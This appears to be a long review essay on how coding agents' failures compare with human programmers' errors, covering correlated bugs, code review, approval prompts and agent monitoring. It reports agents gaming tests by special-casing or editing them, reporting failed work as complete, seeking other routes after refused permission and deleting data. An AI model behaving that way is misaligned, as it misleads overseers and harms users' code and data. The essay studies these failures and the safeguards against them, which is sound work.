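Suppose that the calendar library's tests check the dates 29 February 1900 and 29 February 2100. A proper fix applies the leap-year rule to every century. A special-cased one rejects only those two dates, and so passes both tests but still accepts 29 February 2200. An agent could also edit the tests to expect the wrong answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure. (A weak check that happens to pass is different, because the agent hasn't shaped the code or the test to get a pass.)

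Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the tests, a fix that only handles the test cases scores as high as a proper one.

The danger is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and special-cases the tests in ten of them, all of which pass. If 2% of proper attempts pass, about 20 of the other 990 will pass. Special-casing then accounts for 1% of all attempts but a third of the rewarded ones, so training favours it strongly. On an easier task, where 80% of proper attempts pass, special-casing would account for only ten of about 802 rewarded attempts, barely more than its share of all attempts.

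Better tests reduce the problem but are hard to write. When Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own hidden tests, some submissions passed a step without doing the required work. The team added a check for each successful attack.

### What experiments on test gaming have found

Zeng and colleagues cite reports from 2025, including one by METR, of leading models earning rewards in unintended ways on coding and optimisation tasks. Such cases can be hard to judge, because unusual code may be a poor attempt at a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using versions of coding tasks that no legitimate solution can pass. For example, the instructions might require the calendar library to reject 29 February 2100 while a test requires it to accept that date, so any patch that passes violates the instructions.

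Leading models of the time frequently cheated on these tasks. Stronger models generally cheated more often, so greater ability alone did not solve the problem. A stronger model may be better at finding ways to pass, even if it is no more inclined to look for them. These results don't show how often models game tests in ordinary work, where a proper solution usually exists.

More recent evidence comes from Epoch's experiment, where models repeated training runs to exploit the randomness in the measure, without altering the measure itself. If a useless method's scores vary by chance and follow a bell curve, the best of ten separate runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Owen and Bye think the models were probably reward hacking, because the transcripts show that they recognised the problem and went ahead anyway.

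Another experiment from 2026 found no such behaviour. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) ("Forget it, AI can't do research for you yet"), a Chinese republication of an article from the publisher Nature Portfolio, describes a study by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two computer science papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The system detected its own fabrications and did not game the task. Its papers were poor, however, and the researchers who wrote the original papers gave them overall scores of one and two out of six.

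The difference may come from how the experiments measured success. Epoch gave its models a numerical score to beat, whereas human experts judged the papers in the other study. If that is the reason, agents should game a task more often when a single number decides the outcome. But the two experiments involved only three tasks and used different models, so the difference could also be due to chance.

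### People who work to a metric

People also game measures of their work. A support team with a bonus for closing requests may close some without solving them. Scientists sometimes repeat an analysis in different ways and report only the best result, much as the models in Epoch's experiment did. In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, programmers had a target much like an agent's, and some deleted the check that had failed. Some of them may have believed that their patches were proper fixes, and an agent's "thought" sometimes suggests the same belief about its own patch.

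Test gaming by models therefore resembles human gaming. It probably also occurs under similar conditions, since a measure that is easier to satisfy than the real goal should encourage both people and models to game it. The causes only partly overlap. An employee can weigh a bonus against the risk of getting caught, but a model was rewarded during training and gains nothing more by passing a customer's tests.

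That last difference is the best reason to call test gaming novel. The agent may special-case a test even when the developer would much rather be told that the test is wrong. An employee with no bonus at stake would have little reason to do this, so removing the incentive should stop the employee but not the agent. However, people do keep habits they learned under an old incentive. A programmer who spent years at a company that rewarded only passing tests might keep writing code for the tests after changing jobs.

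Misunderstanding is another possible explanation. If a developer says "make the tests pass", an agent that changes a test has followed the wording but perhaps not the intention. A researcher could give programmers and agents the same task, with tests that contradict the instructions. Half of each group would get only the task, and the other half would also be told that the instructions take priority and that they may stop and report a conflict. If this guidance reduced cheating among both programmers and agents, much of the cheating would come from an unclear request or the lack of an acceptable alternative. If it reduced cheating only among programmers, the agents' test gaming would count as a novel failure.

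## Which errors agents share with people and with each other

Programmers and agents can make the same kinds of error in different proportions, or in the same proportions but in different places. Suppose people and agents each write the same 100 date functions for a calendar library, and each group gets the leap-year rule wrong in ten. Their error rates for that rule are equal. Comparing the two versions of each function will expose all the mistakes if the groups got different functions wrong, but none if they made the same mistake in the same ten.

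### Warnings in human and AI-written code

The largest comparisons of error types use static analysis, in which a tool searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared about 507,000 Python and Java functions from open-source projects with versions that three language models wrote from the same descriptions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added C functions, for a total of 787,562.

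In all three languages, models tended to write functions that accept an input and never use it. The table shows this warning's share of each author's total in Python and C, calculated from Improta and colleagues' counts.

| Author of the code | Python | C |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 8% |
| OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 for Python, gpt-oss-20B for C) | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 35% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37% | 22% |

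People's Java code more often drew warnings about functions with too many branches, while the models often left in the kind of print statements used for debugging. In Python, GPT-3.5's code had 13,419 security warnings about command injection, a flaw that can let an attacker run commands on the machine, compared with 2,243 for people's code. In C, people's code had more high-severity security warnings than any model's, mostly about writing past the end of a block of memory.

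A warning doesn't necessarily mean the code has a bug. An unused input may be harmless, and a function sometimes has to accept one to fit the rest of a project. A single rule against using parts of a program whose names mark them as internal produced 47% of the warnings about people's Python code. Cotroneo and colleagues note that developers often break this rule on purpose. Without that rule, unused inputs would make up about 12% of people's Python warnings, still a smaller share than for any of the models.

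People and models also worked under different conditions. The people wrote their functions inside a project, and many had probably revised them over time. The models were given only a description and the function's first line, so they may have left an input unused because its purpose wasn't explained. Their functions were about half as long as people's, and Improta and colleagues suggest the models left out error handling and unusual cases. Static analysis will miss many such omissions because it mostly checks the code that is there.

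The models were also old (GPT-3.5 dates from 2023), and none of them worked as an agent. When Improta and colleagues tried the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, about two thirds of its answers still produced defect warnings, but they had deliberately chosen tasks that tended to produce warnings. The models also differed greatly from one another. In Python, Qwen's code had three times as many warnings as GPT-3.5's, with people's code in between. These results therefore describe a few particular models better than AI-written code in general.

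### Bugs that agents find and maintainers fix

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared people with current agents on real bugs. Their benchmark covers bugs agents find in existing code, not bugs agents write.

Paina and colleagues took copies of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They used language models to search the next 18 months of changes for bug fixes and to check which of those bugs were already in the copies. This gave them 2,457 bugs that maintainers had thought worth fixing. The list contains some errors, since a manual check of 100 entries rejected 12.

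When agents audited a whole project in one session, each of the two models tested produced fewer than 100 findings across all 20 projects and found less than 1% of the maintainers' bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects' files into 740 groups and ran a separate session on each, which raised the share of bugs found roughly tenfold.

The study tested ten models, nine of them on all 20 projects. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of the bugs on the maintainers' list (its recall). At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug on that list (its precision). Stronger models and longer reasoning raised recall mainly by producing more findings.

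Most of the findings appear to be valid despite the low precision. A panel of language models tried to reproduce 100 findings from each of nine models and, excluding those it could not decide, judged 85% valid. That figure may be slightly high, because a researcher who graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts accepted fewer. Of the 131 findings on which both reached a decision, the panel accepted 112 and the researcher 103. Even a perfect bug finder would have low precision, because maintainers will keep fixing bugs after the 18 months end. Paina and colleagues estimate that a list of exactly the bugs maintainers will fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47%.

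So agents mostly found real bugs, but not the ones that maintainers fixed. The two sets also contained different kinds of bug. A language model sorted them all into 33 types, and these five show some of the largest differences:

| Type of bug | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| No handling of a boundary value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
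| Missing branch for a kind of input the program supports | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect description of the data a public function accepts or returns | 4.5% | 1.1% |

In the calendar library, an agent would be more likely to report a condition that uses "greater than" instead of "at least", while a maintainer would be more likely to fix a function that reads dates in two of the three documented formats.

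Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one version of an operating system, were also more common among the maintainers' fixes (10.8%) than among the agents' findings (4.7%). The same was true of bugs that someone has to notice by looking at the output or using the program (3.8% versus 0.7%).

### Reading code and using it

The agents in *PROBE* mainly read code, whereas maintainers often learn of a bug when the program fails for a user. A missing date format is easy to notice for a user who needs it but hard to notice in the code, because no line is wrong. People who read the same files to look for bugs might have produced a list much like the agents'. The differences in the table may therefore come more from how bugs are found than from how agents and people reason.

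Maintainers also choose which bugs to fix. They may knowingly leave a wrong comparison in place because it has never affected a user. Paina and colleagues argue that a lack of time cannot fully explain why bugs go unfixed, because the unfixed bugs would then be of the same types as the fixed ones. That would follow only if maintainers picked bugs at random. If they start with the bugs that users complain about, a lack of time would leave a different mix of types unfixed.

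Agents found the same bugs as one another far more often than they found the bugs that maintainers had fixed, even within a single type of bug. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times. For the median type, one run was 6.3 times as likely to find a bug on another run's list as a bug that maintainers had fixed. The overlap extended to other models. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a maintainer-fixed bug if none of nine Luna runs had found it, and an 87% chance if all nine had. A shared preference for certain types of bug would have raised the chance only to between 12% and 17%.

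The runs were far from identical, though. On average, only 57% of the findings from one Luna run also appeared in another.

### What correlated errors are

Errors are correlated when several programmers, models or reviewers make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance. For example, all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 false package names.

Correlation matters most when one checker is supposed to catch what another misses. Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, the second will miss 20% of the bugs that the first missed, so 4% will get past both. In general, for two checkers with the same miss rate,

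P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same bugs. With p = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Bugs that both miss | Chance that the second misses a bug the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
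| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many bugs get past both checkers as at zero, although neither checker has become any worse.

Two checkers can make correlated errors without thinking alike, because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 300 bugs, and both checkers always catch the 200 obvious ones. Each checker independently has a 60% chance of missing each of the other 100. Each will miss about 60 bugs, or 20% of the total, and both will miss the same 36 or so, or 12%. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, due entirely to the difference in difficulty. Such differences could partly explain the overlap between agents in *PROBE*, since some bugs are plain to anyone who reads the code.

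### Programs that fail together

The classic experiment on correlated errors in programming tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs, since a vote can't correct an error that most of them make. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. The versions were very reliable individually, but Knight and Leveson found substantially more tests on which several failed together than independence would predict.

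*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of the original programmers, who were students at two universities. The program decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. As in the original experiment, each version had to pass 200 random tests before being run on a million more. Ron and colleagues tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a version that passed.

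Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed in the main test. The failures of the other 21 were strongly correlated. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 versions, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these 121 pairs came from different companies' agents or used different programming languages.

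Most of the faulty versions shared a mistake in geometry. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle that circle is much too large, so the program reports that the points don't fit when they do. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. A clearer specification would prevent the angle failures but might not prevent the mistake about circles.

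Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor version, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. But 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. Voting helped least with the shared mistakes, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

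### Correlated errors among language models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each solution failed. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share about one failure by chance (6 × 5 / 30). On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicted. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, 72% did.

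Using different models reduced the overlap in failures. When groups of three or five programs mixed models, voting achieved 44% of the improvement it would bring if failures were independent, compared with 24% to 27% for groups from a single model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Even the most reliable pair of models did not beat the best single model, so adding a weaker model for variety may not help.

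Counting shared test failures can understate how similar the mistakes are. In one problem, which involved working out how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. Counting can also overstate the similarity, because the calculation of how many failures would be shared by chance assumes that all tests are equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary and extreme inputs separately to reduce this problem, but tests within each group still vary in difficulty.

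*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, this happened 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but agreement was also high between accurate models from different companies.

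Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both results could be right even though they seem to conflict. Weak models may fail together on simple things. In one contest problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions that were too slow, while the strongest models avoided the mistake. Accurate models miss only the hardest multiple-choice questions, which may each have one especially tempting wrong answer. They will also agree on a "wrong" answer whenever the answer key is mistaken.

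Neither study included the leading models of late 2026 or tested agents that could run and correct their code. The experiment by Ron and colleagues did use agents, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's Codex avoided a mistake that several other agents shared, and none of its 11 versions failed on any input. But most versions never failed on this task, so the experiment can't show how the best agents' errors overlap on harder work.

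### Whether people and agents miss the same bugs

A person and an agent could make a better pair of checkers than two people or two agents if their errors are less correlated. Testing this would require comparing how correlated errors are between people, between agents, and between people and agents. *PROBE* comes closest, because it shows that agents' findings overlap more with one another than with maintainers' fixes. It has no figure for the overlap between people, since nobody can repeat the same project's 18 months with a second set of maintainers. It also records what maintainers fixed, and they may have seen bugs they didn't fix.

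In the two experiments with the launch program, people and agents worked from the same specification, and failures were correlated within each group. Geometry caused trouble for both. According to Ron and colleagues, later analysis of the 1986 programs found that a few kinds of fault accounted for most of the joint failures, and that the most prominent were in geometric calculations. This suggests that people and agents find some of the same parts of the task hard. The comparison is rough because Ron and colleagues did not compare the two groups input by input, so their results don't show whether people's versions and agents' versions would fail together. Running both groups' versions on the same million inputs would answer that question for this program.

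Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. This may overstate how similar the models' errors are, because both differences use the same human rating. If the person misjudged a résumé, both models would appear to be wrong in the same direction, which would raise the correlation even if their own errors were unrelated.

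Other studies compared the general similarity of outputs rather than errors. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Improta and colleagues found that code from different models was closer in style to other models' code than to people's. If models' errors are as alike as their writing, they should be more correlated than people's errors. But programs in different styles can contain the same fault, as the missile programs in three languages did.

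People's and agents' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some bugs are hard for everyone. How far they overlap probably depends on the kind of bug. Both people and agents can spot a wrong comparison by reading the right line carefully. Overlapping chart labels are obvious to a person who opens the chart, but an agent that only reads the drawing code can easily miss them. Paina and colleagues suggest that methods that use software as its users do could find bugs more like the ones maintainers fix. If so, agents that can run the program and look at the result would probably miss bugs more like the ones people miss, which would reduce the advantage of having a person as the second checker.

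## What the comparison implies for oversight

Software teams already limit the damage from programmers' errors with code review, tests, restricted access and backups. Many agent failures resemble those errors, so the same safeguards may catch them too, but the resemblance doesn't guarantee it.

Safeguards that work for human programmers may not work for coding agents, even when the agents fail in humanlike ways. A humanlike failure matches a human error in its form and the conditions under which it occurs, but a safeguard can also depend on who made the error and how much work they produce. Code review, for example, works best when faulty code looks faulty, its author learns from criticism and can answer for the work, and reviewers miss different things than the author does and have time to read what they approve. Any of these conditions may not hold for an agent, even when it makes exactly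 the mistake a programmer would.

### How many defects reviewers find

Code review misses many defects even when people write the code. In *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2006) combined earlier results and found that inspections, broadly defined as reading code or documents to find defects, caught 34% of defects on average. The median was 30%, and individual results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%. Tests caught about 50% on average. Wagner weighted every result equally, regardless of study size, so the averages are only a rough guide.

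In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted two bugs in a five-file change and asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review it as they normally would. In one bug, a discount meant for customers at membership levels 2 to 4 left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" statement caused the wrong shipping charge on UK orders. About half of the reviewers found each bug, but 30 found neither. Reviewers found the discount bug more often when its file came first (34 of 56) than when it came last (18 of 50).

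*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that this doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers find, since a reviewer could find every bug and still write mostly about naming and layout. The same limitation applies to the finding, cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), that 75% of the defects found in review affect maintainability.

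So even if review worked equally well on agents' code, it might miss half or more of the humanlike faults.

### Faults in plain view

Reviewers can overlook a fault that is easy to see if they are looking for something else. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 people reviewed code with two security problems. The code could write users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instructions, one (3%) noticed the logging problem and seven (21%) noticed the use of MD5. Of the 117 told to look for security problems, about 46% noticed the first and 62% the second. Giving some of them a checklist as well made no significant difference.

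Reviewers depend on cues about where to look. A programmer who doesn't fully understand a task often gives some by asking questions or leaving a note that she is unsure. Agents give fewer, since they often report failed work as complete without mentioning any problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that it was correct. A tidy description may also mislead reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that people responded faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions were better structured, though a faster response isn't necessarily less careful.

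Reviewers may compensate by being more suspicious. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. They reported paying more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent than to the usual cues about an author. These are self-reports, however, and reviewers in the file-order experiment were often wrong about what influenced them. More than 70% thought the position of the discount bug had made no difference to them.

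### Learning from mistakes and answering for them

Review also spreads knowledge. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, another study at Microsoft, found that reviews were less about defects than people expected and had other benefits, such as greater awareness of colleagues' work. An agent, however, may start its next session without a correction it received in review.

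A team can carry a reviewer's correction into later sessions by saving it in a file that the agent reads at the start of each one. This could work better than telling one programmer, because the correction then applies to every later session. But agents sometimes ignore written instructions, so it is safer to turn the correction into a test. Reviewers still learn when an agent writes the code. Czerwonka and colleagues report that programmers found only 33% of review comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third time reviewing it.

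Someone also has to explain the change and take responsibility if it fails. Respondents to the practitioner survey were more likely to withhold approval of an AI-written change when they were still unsure about it, and they valued a clear statement of who owned it. The natural owner is the developer who started the agent, but then the work may get no independent review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests on GitHub. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. The same agent also produced 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged pull requests, so later repairs may not involve anyone else either.

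### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second checker adds little if it misses the same bugs as the first. Agents' findings in *PROBE* overlapped more with one another than with maintainers' fixes, which is a reason to have people review agents' code. In practice, the reviewer is often another model. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent and human pull requests in the same projects. Of the agent pull requests that received a review, 58% were reviewed only by AI tools and 8% only by people. For human pull requests, the figures were 53% and 25%.

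*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that models may favour output that resembles their own and calls for public records that distinguish independent review from a product checking its own work.

AI reviewers also miss many faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 agent-written Django patches. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches on its low-effort setting and 45% on high. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku models accepted 49% and 51% on high. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected the patch in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches.

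The researchers judged about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests to be wrong. If a team accepted only patches that Opus approved on high effort, roughly one in eleven would still be wrong. The review is worthwhile, but too weak to rely on alone. These figures may understate the reviewers' skill, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer in this way.

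In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best AI review systems caught about a third of known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a reviewer can seem helpful and still miss most bugs. The best result is close to Wagner's average for human inspections, but the defects were different, so it doesn't follow that AI and human reviewers are equally good.

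*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents make human inspection unnecessary. It correctly points out that human reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors, but neither experiment shows that AI reviewers have overcome this weakness. *CR-Bench-v2* recommends using AI reviewers to help human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

### More code than people can read

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that they had nearly reached the target ten months later. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. AI tools soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

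Yet the rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. The tests and AI reviewers may have made up for the lighter human review, or human review may never have caught many serious bugs. Some harm may also take longer to appear, especially if fewer people now understand the code.

Evidence from public projects is mixed on whether reviewers become less careful with agents' code as they see more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines by the end than at the start. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, in which people respond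 less to something the more often they meet it, but they can't rule out that agents' code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found rising approval, but not the predicted shift towards lower-effort language in comments.

Agarwal and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. Both findings could be right if more pull requests now get a review but each review is lighter.

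Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. But comment counts are an imperfect measure of review effort. Duma and colleagues found that about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with 2% on human pull requests.

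Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agents' pull requests overall had no recorded review, but in projects with both agent and human authors, the share was 29% for agents and 35% for humans. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent pull requests in those projects and 31% of the human ones. Agents' code may therefore get little human review mainly because much human code gets little too.

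### The case for new safeguards

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that people make fairly predictable errors, which cluster at the edges of their knowledge, become more common when they are tired or distracted, and often come with an admission of ignorance. A language model's errors, they write, seem to come at random, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. They want researchers to make models err in more human ways and to invent safeguards for the errors that remain. Because a model doesn't lose patience as a person would, one safeguard would be to ask it the same question many times in different words and combine the answers.

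The essay describes language models in general, and coding agents fit only part of the description. Agents do often sound confident about failed work, but their errors are far from random, since an agent often fails the same tasks on every attempt and models keep inventing the same package names. This limits the value of asking repeatedly, because combining answers does little to correct an error that most of the answers share.

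Many controls work whatever caused the error, which is the best reply to Schneier and Sanders. An agent without permission to delete the live database can't delete it, whether through a slip, a misread instruction or an error no person would make. Schneier and Sanders accept that some safeguards against human mistakes will also help with AI mistakes.

Tests, permissions and backups act on the result of a coding agent's work, so they can be useful whether or not its failures resemble human errors. The resemblance matters much more for training, warnings and explanations. These work by changing what the author does, so relying on them requires evidence that agents respond as people do. Knowing the conditions under which failures occur also helps a team decide where to put tests, permissions and backups.

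### A safeguard for each failure

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation and loops | A limit on attempts, then a fresh session | Shen, Tang and colleagues: 39% of well-timed restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing |
| Tests that can't detect the bug | A new test must first fail on the old code | Xu and Wu: results from the buggy code reduced weak submissions but did not measurably raise success |
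| Faulty fixes | Regression tests and staged release | Böhme and colleagues: over half of wrong human patches broke something that had worked; Wagner: tests caught about half of defects |
| Destructive actions | Narrow permissions and separate backups | The accidents at GitLab, Replit and PocketOS |
| Invented packages | A list of approved packages | The mechanism: the installer refuses any name not on the list |
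| False reports | Reading results instead of summaries | Yang and colleagues: 37% of agents' reports made a false or unsupported claim |
| Code written to fit the tests | Tests the agent cannot see | Shen, Zhang and Wang: stronger tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed |

The only safeguards in the table that researchers have tried on agents are restarts, feedback on weak checks, and unseen tests. The case for the others rests on accidents, older research on programmers, or reasoning about how the safeguard works.

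Restarts need good timing. Stopping the agent after three identical errors is cruder than estimating its chance of success, but a team can do this without knowing anything about the model.

A test that fails on the old code can detect the original bug but may miss a new one, such as the calendar patch's rejection of 29 February 2000. A regression test, which checks that something still works after a change, would catch this error if it included that date. If it didn't, a staged release would limit the harm by giving the new version to a small share of users first. *What do we know about defect detection methods* (2006) supports combining methods in this way, because different methods find different types of defect.

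Backups protect data only if the agent's credentials can't delete them, and at PocketOS they could. Teams should also practise restoring backups, because doing so would have exposed GitLab's broken backup program before the accident.

A list of approved packages blocks a package name that the agent invented, even after an attacker has registered it. But someone has to check each addition to the list, and the list gives no protection if the reviewer approves whatever the agent requests.

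Reading results means looking at the output of the tests and confirming which version of the code they ran on.

Unseen tests work because an agent can't write code to fit tests it hasn't seen. The protection weakens if the agent sees the results after every attempt and can revise until it passes. Unseen tests can also be unfair. Shen, Zhang and Wang reviewed 60 patches that the stronger tests had rejected and reclassified eight as correct, mostly because the test required a detail missing from the bug report.

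### Approval prompts

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, which in principle puts a human check before every destructive action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Human-factors research gives good reason to expect this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites findings that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

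Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an early Anthropic figure of 93% for Claude Code's approval rate, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives 97%. These rates alone don't show that users were careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of commands.

According to Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop consistent with habituation. A classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall during a session. Testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run for longer without interruption, but the gap is still very large.

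Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That is plausible, although a user may reject a plan to improve it. Asking people fewer questions, each about something they can judge, would make sense.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

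Users can also approve requests frequently for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests fatigue and pressure to deliver. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission, so refusing one command may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal.

A sandbox, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, makes many permission prompts unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Anthropic warns that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability. The classifier is more convenient, but it let through 116 of the dangerous commands, so it doesn't replace narrow permissions and separate backups.

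People may also shift from approving each step to watching the whole run. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This could be a better use of their attention if they are watching when something goes wrong, though a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves little time to step in.

### Automatic recovery

Another model can do some of the work of monitoring a coding agent. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs alongside its coding agents. At regular intervals, a second model reads the agent's trajectory so far and looks for signs of trouble. If it finds any, it adds a correction to the agent's input, such as an instruction to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. The agent keeps working during these checks, so the user doesn't have to wait.

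Nanda and colleagues first used a model to look for misbehaviour in nearly 43,000 trajectories and found it in 29.2%. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16.0%, repeatedly misused its tools in 14.0%, made changes nobody had requested in 6.6% and got stuck in a loop in 5.2%. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% compared with 18.7%) but looped more often (3.6% compared with 2.2%).

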